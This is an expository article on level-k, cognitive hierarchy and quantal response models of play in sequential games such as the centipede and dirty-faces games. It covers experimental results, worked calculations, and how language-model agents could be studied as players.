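# Level-k and quantal-response models of how language-model agents play sequential games

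## Sequential games, backward induction and how people depart from it

Level-k models and quantal response models are the two main families of theory that behavioural economists use to predict how imperfectly rational people play games. In economics, a game is any situation in which what one party gets depends on what the others do, such as haggling over a used car or a price war. In a level-k model, people reason only a few steps about what the others will do. In a quantal response model, they choose noisily and know that everyone else does too. Economists tested both families on human subjects, mostly students. Software agents that run on large language models can now bargain and trade with one another, which raises the question of whether level-k and quantal response models describe them too.

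Sequential games, in which players move in turn and see some or all of the earlier moves before they choose, are the hardest cases for the assumption of perfect rationality. A well-known example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which enlarges the pot and gives the other player the same choice. The payoffs below come from the four-move version that McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran with real money in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*.

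| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

### Solving the game from the end

A strategy specifies an action for every point at which a player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Player 1 moves at most twice and so has four strategies, two of which ("take at move 1, take at move 3" and "take at move 1, pass at move 3") lead to the same play. The planned action at move 3 still matters in these two strategies, because what player 1 would do there determines what passing at move 2 is worth to player 2. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other player will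 do.

Backward induction solves the game from its last decision to its first, assuming that every later mover chooses what is best for them. At move 4, player 2 can take $3.20 or pass and get $1.60, so player 2 takes. Player 1 anticipates this at move 3 and takes $1.60, because passing would lead to only $0.80. At move 2, player 2 takes $0.80, because passing would leave them with $0.40 after player 1 takes. At move 1, player 1 therefore takes $0.40 rather than pass and end up with $0.20. The two players earn $0.50 in total, out of a possible $8.00.

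The game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to take at every opportunity. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that remain mutual best responses from every point in the game onward. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, writes the condition as u(s | x) ≥ u(s′ | x), where x is any decision point, s is the set of plans, s′ is the same set with the plan of the player who moves at x changed, and u is that player's expected payoff from x on. The better-known Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition. It requires mutual best responses only from the start of the game, so it allows plans that include bad choices at points the game never reaches. Suppose player 2 plans to take at move 2 but to pass at move 4. Player 1 still does best to take at once, which ends the game, so player 2 loses nothing by planning to pass at move 4. That pair of plans is a Nash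 equilibrium but isn't subgame-perfect, because player 2 would give up $1.60 by passing if the game reached move 4.

The backward-induction argument depends on what players believe about later moves. Player 1 takes at move 1 only because they are confident that player 2 would take at move 2, and player 2 would do so because they are confident that player 1 would take at move 3. The game theorist Philip Reny argued in 1992 that player 2 cannot keep this confidence if player 1 passes at move 1. Player 2 has then seen player 1 do something that no player in the argument would do, and has no obvious reason to expect player 1 to follow backward induction at move 3.

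A small doubt that the next mover will take is enough to make passing the better choice. Let p be the probability that the next mover passes. If player 1 passes at move 1 and plans to take at move 3, the expected payoff is 1.60p + 0.20(1 − p) dollars, which exceeds the $0.40 from taking immediately when p is above 1/7. Because both pots double with every pass, the same threshold applies at moves 2 and 3. At move 4 there is no next mover, so taking pays more whatever the player believes.

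### What people do

McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects were 138 undergraduates from Caltech and Pasadena City College, who played over a computer network. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), in Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science, reports that every first mover in a session played every second mover exactly once, so nobody could exploit what they had learned about a particular opponent. One of the 138 subjects took at every opportunity, and nine passed even at move 4. One player earned $75 in less than an hour, whereas equilibrium play over ten games would have earned $7, including the $3 show-up fee.

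Each subject played ten rounds in the same role. From the original data, Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, worked out where the four-move games ended in the first and last rounds:

| Game ended | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take at move 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Take at move 2 | 28% | 48% |
| Take at move 3 | 38% | 35% |
| Take at move 4 | 24% | 3% |
| Nobody took | 10% | 3% |

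Play moves towards the equilibrium with practice but is still far from it after ten rounds. On these shares, the few who took at move 1 in the last round were also giving up money. Player 2 passed at move 2 a little under half the time, so passing and then taking at move 3 was worth about $0.84 on average, against $0.40 for taking at once. In the first round it was worth about $1.21. But by round 10 only about 15 percent of the players who reached move 3 passed there, which is almost exactly the rate at which player 2 earns the same on average from passing at move 2 as from taking. Ho and Su also found larger departures in longer games. In the first round of a six-move version, about two thirds of games ended at move 4 or 5.

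The finding that people depart from backward induction in the centipede game has held up. In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), play began away from the equilibrium and moved towards it somewhat faster than in the original experiment. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) systematically reviewed the experimental literature and concluded that people pass frequently except under certain extreme conditions.

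Subjects may have passed out of altruism or to make the pot grow. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) removed those motives by keeping the total fixed. The two pots started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of one pot into the other, making the split more unequal. Taking at move 1 was therefore both the selfish choice and the fair one, and passing did not increase the total. More than half the games still went past the first move, although they ended early, with the rate of taking rising steeply after each pass. Altruism cannot explain why those games continued past the first move. The contrast with the growing-pot game does leave room for altruism, or a preference for a larger total, as part of the explanation for passing there.

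### The dispute over chess players

If students fail to take early because they cannot reason backwards, chess professionals should do better. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that they do. In their field experiment, 69 percent of the chess players took at move 1, including every Grandmaster (the highest title in chess). The researchers then brought chess players and students into the laboratory and told them whom they were facing. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, tabulate the results, with 200 games in each pairing. Students took at move 1 in 3 percent of games against other students and in 30 percent against chess players. Chess players did so in 37.5 percent of games against students and in 72.5 percent against each other. Facing a chess player does not make a student ten times better at backward induction, so a good part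 of the increase among students must come from what they expected their opponents to do.

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the field experiment at two American chess tournaments and got the opposite result. They recruited 206 players for a six-move game whose payoffs started at $4 and $1 and could reach $256 and $64. Only 3.9 percent of first movers ended the game on the first move, and none of the sixteen Grandmasters among them did. More than a third of the players who reached the last move passed, even though passing was certain to cost them $64.

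Levitt and colleagues also had the same people play a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second mover can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. This strategy doesn't depend on kindness or beliefs about the opponent, so the race tests backward reasoning more cleanly than the centipede game. In 57 percent of pairs, a player found the solution at the first possible point. When players could add numbers from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on, and that share fell to under 13 percent. This suggests that many had spotted a pattern in round numbers more than they had reasoned backward from 100. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. In the centipede game, they had ten chances between them to take at move 1 and never did. One Grandmaster said he continued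 because his opponent was a friend he could trust.

Nobody has fully explained why these two similar experiments produced such different results. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often make cooperative deals, such as agreed draws and prearranged splits of the prize money. Levin and Zhang fit both data sets with one model, in which a player expects some fraction of opponents to move at random. The best-fitting fraction is zero for the chess players in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory and one half for those at the American tournaments. This explanation may well be right, but Levin and Zhang inferred the players' beliefs from the same choices those beliefs are supposed to explain. It is safer to conclude only that passing in a centipede game is poor evidence that someone cannot reason backwards.

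### Four explanations for one pattern

Researchers have offered four main explanations for passing. Players may reason only a step or two about each other, and so not carry backward induction all the way to the first move. They may choose with some noise, making a mistake less often the more money it would lose them. They may care about the other player's payoff. At move 4, someone who values the other player's dollar at more than about 29 cents does better by passing. Or they may be selfish and rational but unsure that the other player is, in which case passing can be the best response.

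McKelvey and Palfrey first explained their data by combining two of these explanations. If subjects believe there is a small chance their opponent is an altruist, selfish players have a reason to imitate altruists early on, and the probability of taking rises as the pot grows. After the constant-sum results, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey turned to quantal response equilibrium, which does not assume any altruists and fitted those data best of the models they compared.

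A single set of centipede data rarely separates the candidate explanations, because each can raise the chance of a pass above one in seven and make taking more common towards the end. For example, a player 1 who passes at move 1 and takes at move 3 may be thinking one step ahead and expecting player 2 to wait, may have passed by mistake, may be mildly altruistic, or may be reasoning carefully but have doubts about player 2. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the game. Keeping the total payoff constant removes the reward for generosity, and using a known opponent changes the player's beliefs but not their ability. Passing at the last move is also informative, because doubts about the other player cannot explain it.

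Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, distinguish the two families of models by the assumption each one relaxes. Level-k models keep exact best responses but drop mutual consistency, the requirement that each player's belief about the others matches what the others actually do. Quantal response equilibrium relaxes exact best response instead and keeps mutual consistency.

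Subjects' choices also depend on how the experimenter elicits them. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had the same subjects play six centipede games in three ways: move by move, by writing down a full plan in advance, and by naming only the point at which they would first take. In standard theory the three are equivalent. Subjects took later when they named only a stopping point than under either of the other methods, while full plans and move-by-move play differed significantly in only one of the six games.

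### A language model as a player

To have a language model play a game, an experimenter uses a program that writes a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs, the model's role, the history of play and the required form of the answer, such as the single word "take" or "pass". The program then searches the reply for a legal action, records the move and prompts the other player, which may be a different model or a second copy of the same one (self-play). The model usually retains nothing between calls, so its only information about earlier moves is what the prompt contains. If a reply contains no legal action, the experimenter has to ask again or discard the game.

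The model's moves also depend on whether the experimenter lets it write out its reasoning before it answers, and on the sampling temperature, T, which controls how random the text is. The model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T). Near T = 0 the software almost always draws the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt yields nearly the same move every time. At higher temperatures the moves vary more. When the model writes out its reasoning, the software draws each token of the reasoning in this way too, so two runs can reach different moves through different arguments.

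Predicting how such players behave is useful when one company's buying agent negotiates with another company's selling agent. Whoever instructs the buyer wants to know how the seller will respond to a low first offer or a threat to walk away. An equilibrium calculation predicts a response, but in the centipede game most human first movers would have earned less money by following the equilibrium, because their opponents did not play it. A behavioural model with one or two parameters, estimated from games the agents have already played, could forecast their play in new games.

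## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models in sequential games

Level-k models give each player a level, k, which is the number of steps of reasoning the player does about the others. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and plays the best response to that belief. In general, a level-k player best-responds to the belief that all the others are exactly level k − 1.

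Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 guessing-game experiment is a simple example of level-k reasoning. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so level 1 picks about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0.

Researchers have to assume how level-0 players behave, because level-0 play isn't a best response to any belief and so can't be derived from the theory. Every higher level depends on this assumption. If level-0 players in the guessing game all picked 100, levels 1 to 3 would pick 67, 44 and 30. Most researchers let level 0 choose every available action with equal probability. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, defend this choice because it works the same way in every game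 and needs no game-specific assumptions. Uniform play also makes every move possible, which matters in sequential games. Other researchers have had level 0 choose whatever option stands out, or avoid the option with the worst possible payoff. Some also assume that no actual player is level 0, and that such players exist only in the beliefs of level-1 players.

### The centipede game level by level

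Suppose that in McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move centipede game a level-0 player takes or passes with equal probability at each move.

A level-1 player 1 then expects player 2 to take or pass with equal probability at moves 2 and 4. At move 3, taking pays $1.60 and passing pays (0.80 + 6.40)/2 = $3.60 on average. At move 1, taking pays $0.40. Passing pays $0.20 if player 2 takes at move 2 and an expected $3.60 if player 2 passes, which averages $1.90. The level-1 player 1 therefore passes at both moves.

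A level-1 player 2 expects player 1 to take or pass with equal probability at move 3. Taking at move 2 pays player 2 $0.80. Passing pays $1.80 on average, because player 2 gets $0.40 if player 1 takes at move 3 and can take $3.20 at move 4 if player 1 passes. Player 2 therefore passes at move 2 and takes at move 4.

Level-2 player 1 expects player 2 to take at move 4, and so takes at move 3, for $1.60 instead of $0.80. Level-2 player 2 expects player 1 to pass throughout, and so waits until move 4 to take. Player 2 therefore acts the same at levels 1 and 2, so level-3 player 1 also takes at move 3, as at level 2. Level-3 player 2 expects player 1 to take at move 3, which would leave player 2 with $0.40, and so takes $0.80 at move 2. Level-4 player 1 is the first to expect player 2 to take at move 2, and so takes $0.40 at move 1 rather than end up with $0.20.

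| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes or passes at random | Takes or passes at random |
| 1 | Always passes | Takes at move 4 |
| 2 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 4 |
| 3 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 2 |
| 4 and above | Takes at move 1 | Takes at move 2 |

Neighbouring levels often act alike, because each role changes its behaviour only at every second level. A player 1 who takes at move 3 could be level 2 or level 3, and one who takes at move 1 could be level 4 or any higher level. Early endings give an observer even less information. If player 2 takes at move 2, the observer learns only that player 1 passed once, which any level below 4 might do.

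A player with a low level can still look ahead. Player 1 at level 1 works out the value of every position through to the end of the game without making a mistake. Their only limitation is what they believe about player 2.

Levels 1 and above would behave the same way in this game if level 0 always passed, but that isn't true of every centipede game. In *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010) compared three anchors on six-move games that subjects at two Japanese universities played once each. Level 0 either always passed, chose at random at each move, or chose at random among the possible stopping points. They scored each version by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed outcomes, where closer to zero is better. In a game with a growing pot, all three scored between −56.6 and −57.0, too close to give a real reason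 to prefer one. In a constant-sum game, the always-passing anchor scored −67.8 and the two random ones −57.5 and −56.5. A level-1 player who expects the other player to always pass should wait almost until the end of that game, but 77 percent of the games ended at move 1 or 2.

### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-10 player in a level-k model is certain that everyone else is level 9, which is an odd thing for a sophisticated person to believe. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, gives players more plausible beliefs. A level-k player still thinks that everyone else reasons less deeply, but allows for all the levels from 0 to k − 1 and knows their true relative proportions. If p(l) is the share of level-l players in the population, a level-k player believes that an opponent is level l with probability

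p(l) / [p(0) + p(1) + … + p(k − 1)] for l below k, and zero otherwise.

Researchers usually assume that the shares follow a Poisson distribution, p(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, whose only parameter is the mean level τ. Camerer, Ho and Chong suggested 1.5 as an empirically plausible mean. With that mean, 22 percent of players are level 0, 33 percent level 1, 25 percent level 2, 13 percent level 3 and 7 percent higher. A level-2 player then believes that 40 percent of opponents are level 0 and 60 percent level 1. A level-3 player believes that 28 percent are level 0, 41 percent level 1 and 31 percent level 2. Higher-level players overlook a smaller part of the population, and players at very high levels have nearly correct beliefs about how others will play.

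### Learning about the other player during a game

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models were designed for games in which everyone moves at once. In a sequential game, a player may see a move that they had thought impossible. In the centipede game, for example, a level-5 player 2 is certain that player 1 is level 4 and will take immediately. If player 1 passes, that belief is false, and the level-k model doesn't specify what player 2 should believe instead. Reny's objection to backward induction also applies here, since a first pass undermines the reasoning that ruled it out.

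Burkhard Schipper and Hang Zhou proposed one solution, strong level-k thinking, in 2024. A player assumes that the opponent has the highest level below the player's own that fits the moves so far. If player 2 is level 5 and sees player 1 pass, player 2 would conclude that player 1 is level 3. A level-3 player 1 would take at move 3, so player 2 takes at move 2.

Lin and Palfrey's solution, the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, starts from the spread-out beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy and updates them by Bayes' rule after every move. The weight on each level becomes

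(initial weight on that level) × (probability that a player of that level would have made all the moves seen so far),

divided by the sum of the same product over all levels below k. Since a level-0 player might do anything, no move ever has probability zero and the rule always gives an answer.

Updating beliefs about an opponent's level can change a player's move. If the mean level is 1.5, a level-2 player 1 initially believes that player 2 is level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. At move 2, level 0 passes half the time and level 1 always passes. After a pass, the probability of level 0 falls to (0.4 × 0.5)/(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 25 percent. At move 4, level 0 passes half the time and level 1 never passes, so the chance of another pass is 12.5 percent. Passing at move 3 is worthwhile only if that chance is above one in seven, about 14.3 percent, so player 1 takes.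 Without updating, player 1 would have put the chance at 20 percent and passed.

Lin and Palfrey prove that once a player has ruled out a level for an opponent, the player never considers that level again. So if someone mistakenly chooses an action that is worse than another whatever happens next, every opponent concludes that that player is level 0 and keeps thinking so for the rest of the game. Lin and Palfrey suggest letting all levels choose with some noise, so that an odd move lowers the weight opponents put on the higher levels without ruling them out.

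Players at higher levels do not always play closer to backward induction. In one of Lin and Palfrey's examples, first movers choose the equilibrium action at level 1 and at level 3 and above, but not at level 2. In another, no first mover above level 0 chooses the equilibrium action.

Players in this model also foresee how their own moves will change other people's beliefs, so a sophisticated player may pretend to be a simple one. Lin and Palfrey show this in the chain-store game, in which a shop owner faces a series of potential competitors. A competitor who stays out gets 3 and leaves the owner with 10. If the competitor enters, the owner can share the market, which gives each of them 4, or fight, which gives both nothing. Under backward induction, every competitor enters and the owner always shares. But a level-2 competitor who has seen the owner fight concludes that the owner is level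 0 and would fight half the time, so the competitor stays out. With one more competitor to come, a level-3 owner who fights gives up 4 now and gains 6 later if that competitor is level 2. Fighting is worthwhile if the owner believes the probability of facing a level-2 competitor is above two thirds. In Lin and Palfrey's example, 60 percent of the population is level 2, and the owner believes this probability is 71 percent, which is high enough to justify fighting.

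For centipede games in which each pass adds a constant amount c to both payoffs and the taker always gets 1 more than the other player, Lin and Palfrey solve the model in full. When c is between 1/3 and 1, every move has a cutoff, which is the lowest level that takes there. All higher levels take there as well, and each move needs a cutoff at least one level higher than the move after it. In a game of 2S moves, some level of player 1 takes at the second-to-last move only if the share of level-0 players is below

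2^S / [2^S + (3c − 1)/(1 − c)].

With c = 0.8, the limit is 36 percent in a four-move game (a mean level of about 1.0) and 82 percent in a ten-move game (a mean level of about 0.2). The limit is higher in the longer game because each pass by an opponent halves the weight on level 0 relative to the levels that are sure to pass, so an opponent who has passed four times is unlikely to be choosing at random.

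### Asking for a plan or for one move at a time

The dynamic cognitive hierarchy model makes different predictions depending on whether subjects name a stopping point or play move by move, while backward induction makes the same prediction in both cases. Lin and Palfrey called this the representation effect in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Extensive Form Games* (2022) and renamed it the strategy-reduction effect in their 2024 article.

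The effect comes from how level 0 randomizes. In the four-move game, player 2 can plan to take at move 2, at move 4 or never. A level-0 player who picks one of these plans at random passes at move 2 two thirds of the time, compared with half the time when choosing move by move, so a pass is weaker evidence against level 0. If player 2 passes at move 2, a level-2 player 1 now assigns a 31 percent probability to player 2 being level 0 and a 15.4 percent probability to player 2 passing again at move 4. The latter is just above one in seven, so the level-2 player 1, who took at move 3 in the sequential game, now plans never to take.

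This small change greatly affects the predicted outcomes. The table compares the model's predictions for the four-move game, at a mean level of 1.5, with the first-round choices of McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects, who played move by move.

| Game ends | Predicted, move by move | Predicted, stopping points | Subjects, move by move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take at move 1 | 11% | 7% | 0% |
| Take at move 2 | 10% | 7% | 28% |
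| Take at move 3 | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Take at move 4 | 33% | 56% | 24% |
| Nobody takes | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The move-by-move prediction gets the most common outcome right but has far too few games ending at move 2. All predicted takes at moves 1 and 2 come from level-0 players. Even a very sophisticated player 2 waits, because it believes that enough opponents are level 1 and will pass at move 3. No player above level 0 takes at move 2 unless the mean level exceeds about 3.2. A plain level-k model predicts these takes more easily, because its level-3 player 2 is certain that the opponent is level 2.

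Lin and Palfrey prove that, in their centipede games with steadily growing payoffs, players start taking at least as early when they play move by move as when they choose a stopping point in advance, whatever the distribution of levels. They tested this prediction on data that Bernardo García-Pola and colleagues published in 2020. In that experiment, 151 subjects chose stopping points in advance for 16 games, and another 352 subjects each played one of four of those games move by move. The model predicts earlier endings under move-by-move play in three of the four games and makes no firm prediction for the fourth. Subjects did stop earlier in those three games, clearly in two (p = 0.001 and 0.003) and marginally in the third (p = 0.084), but not in the fourth. The pattern fits the theory, but agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE), the sequential version of quantal response equilibrium,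 also predicts that the two methods will give different results.

Kawagoe and Takizawa found no such difference in their six-move games, where the two methods produced almost identical distributions of outcomes, with p-values above 0.99. However, their subjects first chose a stopping point and then played the same game move by move, without learning the first result, so many may have carried out the plan they had just written down. García-Pola and colleagues' test is better because they used different people for the two methods.

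Pierpaolo Battigalli showed in 2023 that the effect depends on what kind of plan the experimenter asks for. Player 2 has four full plans, two of which take at move 2 and differ only at move 4. A level-0 player who picks among the four at random therefore passes at move 2 half the time, as in move-by-move play, and the predictions for all higher levels stay the same. The predictions change only when the experimenter merges the two plans that take at move 2 into one. Even then, they don't change in what Battigalli calls balanced games, in which, roughly, every action at a given point leaves equally many choices afterwards. Centipede games are unbalanced because taking ends the game and passing does not.

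Battigalli's result fits the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which naming a stopping point delayed taking, but writing a full plan mostly did not. Full plans and move-by-move play are equivalent only if level 0 chooses uniformly and all higher levels best-respond exactly. If the higher levels chose noisily, these two would generally differ as well.

### The dirty-faces game

In a centipede game, players may pass for many reasons besides their beliefs about the other player's reasoning. The dirty-faces game removes most of these other reasons. Each of two players has a clean or a dirty face and can see only the other's. Both hear a public announcement that at least one face is dirty. In each period, a player can wait or claim to have a dirty face. Players want to make the claim as early as possible, but only if it is true.

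A player who sees a clean face knows at once that their own is dirty. A player who sees a dirty face should wait one period. If the other player had seen a clean face, they would have spoken immediately, so their silence proves that both faces are dirty. In equilibrium, both players then speak in period 2.

This proof fails if the other player might be level 0 and silent by chance. Suppose a face is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and the mean level is 1.5. A level-1 player learns nothing from silence, because they believe the other player is choosing at random. A level-2 player thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other player is level 0. If the level-2 player's own face is clean, the other player stays silent in the first period with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent. If it is dirty, a level-1 opponent also stays silent, which raises the probability to 80 percent. The level-2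 player is therefore 80 percent sure that their own face is dirty after one silent period, and 87.5 percent sure after two. A level-3 player, who thinks level 0 is less likely, is already 86 percent sure after one. If both players speak only when at least 85 percent sure, level 3 speaks in period 2 and level 2 in period 3.

Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, proves that when both faces are dirty in the two-person dirty-faces game, higher-level players work out sooner that their own faces are dirty. He also argues that levels estimated from this game are more trustworthy than most level estimates, because nobody gains by imitating a less sophisticated player. If one player delays, the other has less to learn from, and both end up worse off.

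Lin fitted the model to data from the two- and three-person games that Ralph-Christopher Bayer and Mickey Chan ran in 2007. In that experiment, as in an earlier one by Roberto Weber, about half the subjects failed to reason even two steps. The dynamic cognitive hierarchy model fitted the data significantly better than the static version, in which players ignore what they have seen during the game. The dynamic model's fit did not differ significantly from that of AQRE. The data therefore support the assumption that players update their beliefs during the game, but they do not show whether limited depth of reasoning or noisy choice better explains the subjects' failures.

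### Learning from one game to the next

Ho and Su's dynamic level-k model also has players revise their beliefs, but only between games. Level 0 always passes, so the level-k rule is to pass until the last k moves and take from then on. Every player can follow any rule, and chooses the one with the highest payoff given what they expect their opponents to do.

Each player starts with a guess about which rule opponents use, and these guesses follow a Poisson distribution across the population. After every game, the player adds one to the count for the rule that the opponent seemed to use. The player's belief in a rule is its count divided by the total, with the initial guess counting as β past observations. A player who first expects opponents to always pass, and then meets t opponents who do not, gives always passing a weight of β/(β + t). Waiting for the opponent to pass at the last move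 is worthwhile only while this weight is above one in seven, so the player stops doing so after 6β games. The next rule up takes another 42β games to disappear. The model therefore predicts that play will reach backward induction, but very slowly.

Ho and Su fitted this model to McKelvey and Palfrey's data separately for the two colleges. For the Caltech students, the log-likelihood was −305.8, compared with −312.3 for a version without learning and −357.1 for backward induction. The best-fitting β was 0.25, which means players revised their rule after only two games. At the start, 27 percent of these students were level 1, 35 percent level 2, 23 percent level 3 and 15 percent higher. For the Pasadena City College students, the versions with and without learning fitted equally well, at −514.7. Only the Caltech data therefore provide evidence for learning, and the best fit to those data still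 treats 29 percent of outcomes as random errors.

Ho and Su considered learning within a game but left it out of their model, partly because they expected it to make the predictions worse. Their level 0 always passes, so an unexpected pass makes the opponent look less sophisticated and should make player 2 more willing to pass in return. Subjects generally did not behave that way. In Lin and Palfrey's model, level 0 passes only half the time, so a pass can make the opponent look more sophisticated and encourage taking. The two models imply opposite responses to a pass largely because they assume different level-0 behavior.

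### Comparing level-k with quantal response models

Kawagoe and Takizawa compared a level-k model with two quantal response models, AQRE and a version of AQRE in which players think that some opponents are altruists who always pass. They used only the first round of each experiment so that learning would not affect the results. Their level-k model has four levels and no level-0 players, and players at each level are more likely to choose better plans but sometimes choose worse ones. The table shows the log-likelihoods for seven earlier data sets and for their own two experiments.

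| Game | AQRE | AQRE with altruists | Level-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing pot, 4 moves | −48.2 | −43.3 | −37.7 |
| Growing pot, 6 moves | −57.7 | −53.0 | −47.2 |
| Growing pot, 12 moves, stopping points | −120.8 | not estimated | −109.9 |
| Constant sum, 6 moves | −38.5 | −37.8 | −35.9 |
| Constant sum, 10 moves | −97.0 | −96.9 | −99.4 |
| Three players, high stakes | −51.3 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Three players, low stakes | −62.4 | −43.6 | −41.4 |
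| Own experiment, growing pot, 6 moves | −91.9 | −80.2 | −56.6 |
| Own experiment, constant sum, 6 moves | −57.3 | −56.4 | −56.5 |

Level-k fits best in six of the seven earlier data sets, and Kawagoe and Takizawa conclude that limited reasoning explains centipede play better than altruism does. But their level-k model has up to four free parameters, whereas AQRE has one, or two with altruists. The Akaike criterion, a standard correction, subtracts one point of log-likelihood for each parameter. With this correction, level-k still fits clearly better in the two-player games with a growing pot. In the constant-sum and three-player games, it is behind or within a point of the best alternative.

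The result for the four-move game also seems to contain an error. Kawagoe and Takizawa estimate that 48 percent of players are level 1, 23 percent level 2 and 30 percent level 3. They report that, with these shares, the model predicts that nobody takes in 10 percent of games, which matches the data. But in the model every level of player 2 either prefers to take by move 4 or is indifferent, and the estimated noise is small. Recalculating from the reported estimates gives about 1 percent. This lowers the log-likelihood by about five points, which removes most of level-k's lead over AQRE with altruists unless other estimates fit better. An error of that size would not overturn the result of their growing-pot experiment, where level-k leads by more than twenty points.

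## Quantal response equilibrium in sequential games

In quantal response models, people make a mistake more often when it lowers their expected payoff less. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people compared the brightness of two lights and answered more randomly as the difference shrank. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* how economists replaced brightness with expected payoffs.

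Most applications use the logit rule. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the player chooses a with probability

exp(λu(a)) / [exp(λu(a)) + exp(λu(b)) + …],

where the sum covers every available action. With only two actions, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), where x is its payoff advantage over the second. The precision, λ, sets how sharply choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. At λ = 1 per dollar, the player chooses an action that is better by $1 about 73 percent of the time, and at λ = 4 about 98 percent. As λ grows without limit, the logit rule becomes exact best response.

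The logit rule describes one person's choices given what they expect from others. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) adds the requirement that those expectations are correct. Suppose two commuters each choose between a main road, worth 1.25 to a lone driver and 0.25 when both use it, and a back road that is always worth 0.50. If the other commuter takes the main road with probability p, the main road is worth 1.25 − p on average. At λ = 1, a commuter who expects p = 0.55 also takes the main road with probability 0.55, so the expectation is correct and this is a QRE. The value 0.55 is called a fixed point because putting it into the rule gives the same value back. At λ = 10 the fixed point is 0.68, and in the Nash equilibrium p is 0.75. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, who introduced QRE in 1995, proved that a fixed point always exists in finite games and that QRE approaches Nash equilibrium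 as the noise disappears.

### Working the centipede game backwards with noise

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended quantal response equilibrium to sequential games as agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE). AQRE treats each player as a set of separate agents, one for each decision point, each with its own random errors. A player therefore chooses noisily at each move, rather than choosing a whole plan noisily at the start, and allows for the noise in all later choices, including their own.

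Quantal response equilibrium is easier to calculate in the centipede game than in the commuters' problem because each player's expectations concern only later moves. We can therefore calculate it in one pass from the last move to the first. The steps below use McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move payoffs and λ = 1 per dollar.

At move 4, player 2 gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing. The difference is $1.60, so player 2 takes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)) = 0.83.

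At move 3, player 1 gets $1.60 by taking. Passing pays $0.80 if player 2 takes and $6.40 if player 2 passes, for an expected payoff of 0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 6.40 = $1.74. Passing is slightly better, so player 1 takes with probability 0.46.

At move 2, player 2 gets $0.80 by taking. If player 2 passes, player 1 takes at move 3 with probability 0.46 and leaves player 2 with $0.40. Otherwise the game reaches move 4, which is worth $2.93 to player 2 on average, including the chance that player 2 makes a mistake there. Passing is therefore worth $1.75, and player 2 takes with probability 0.28.

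At move 1, player 1 gets $0.40 by taking. Passing gives player 1 $0.20 with probability 0.28 and otherwise leads to move 3, which is worth $1.68 on average. So passing is worth $1.27 on average, and player 1 takes with probability 0.30.

The same steps at λ = 4 give very different results.

| Move | Taking pays | Passing pays, λ = 1 | Chance of taking, λ = 1 | Passing pays, λ = 4 | Chance of taking, λ = 4 |
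|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.20 | $1.60 | 0.83 | $1.60 | 0.998 |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.74 | 0.46 | $0.81 | 0.96 |
| 2 | $0.80 | $1.75 | 0.28 | $0.51 | 0.76 |
| 1 | $0.40 | $1.27 | 0.30 | $0.53 | 0.37 |

A small chance of a late mistake makes early passing worthwhile because the mistake helps the other player far more than it hurts the one who makes it. By passing at move 4, player 2 loses $1.60 and player 1 gains $5.60. At λ = 1, player 2 makes this mistake 17 percent of the time, just above the one-in-seven chance that makes passing at move 3 the better choice for player 1. Player 1 then passes more than half the time at move 3, which makes passing attractive at move 2 and, in turn, at move 1.

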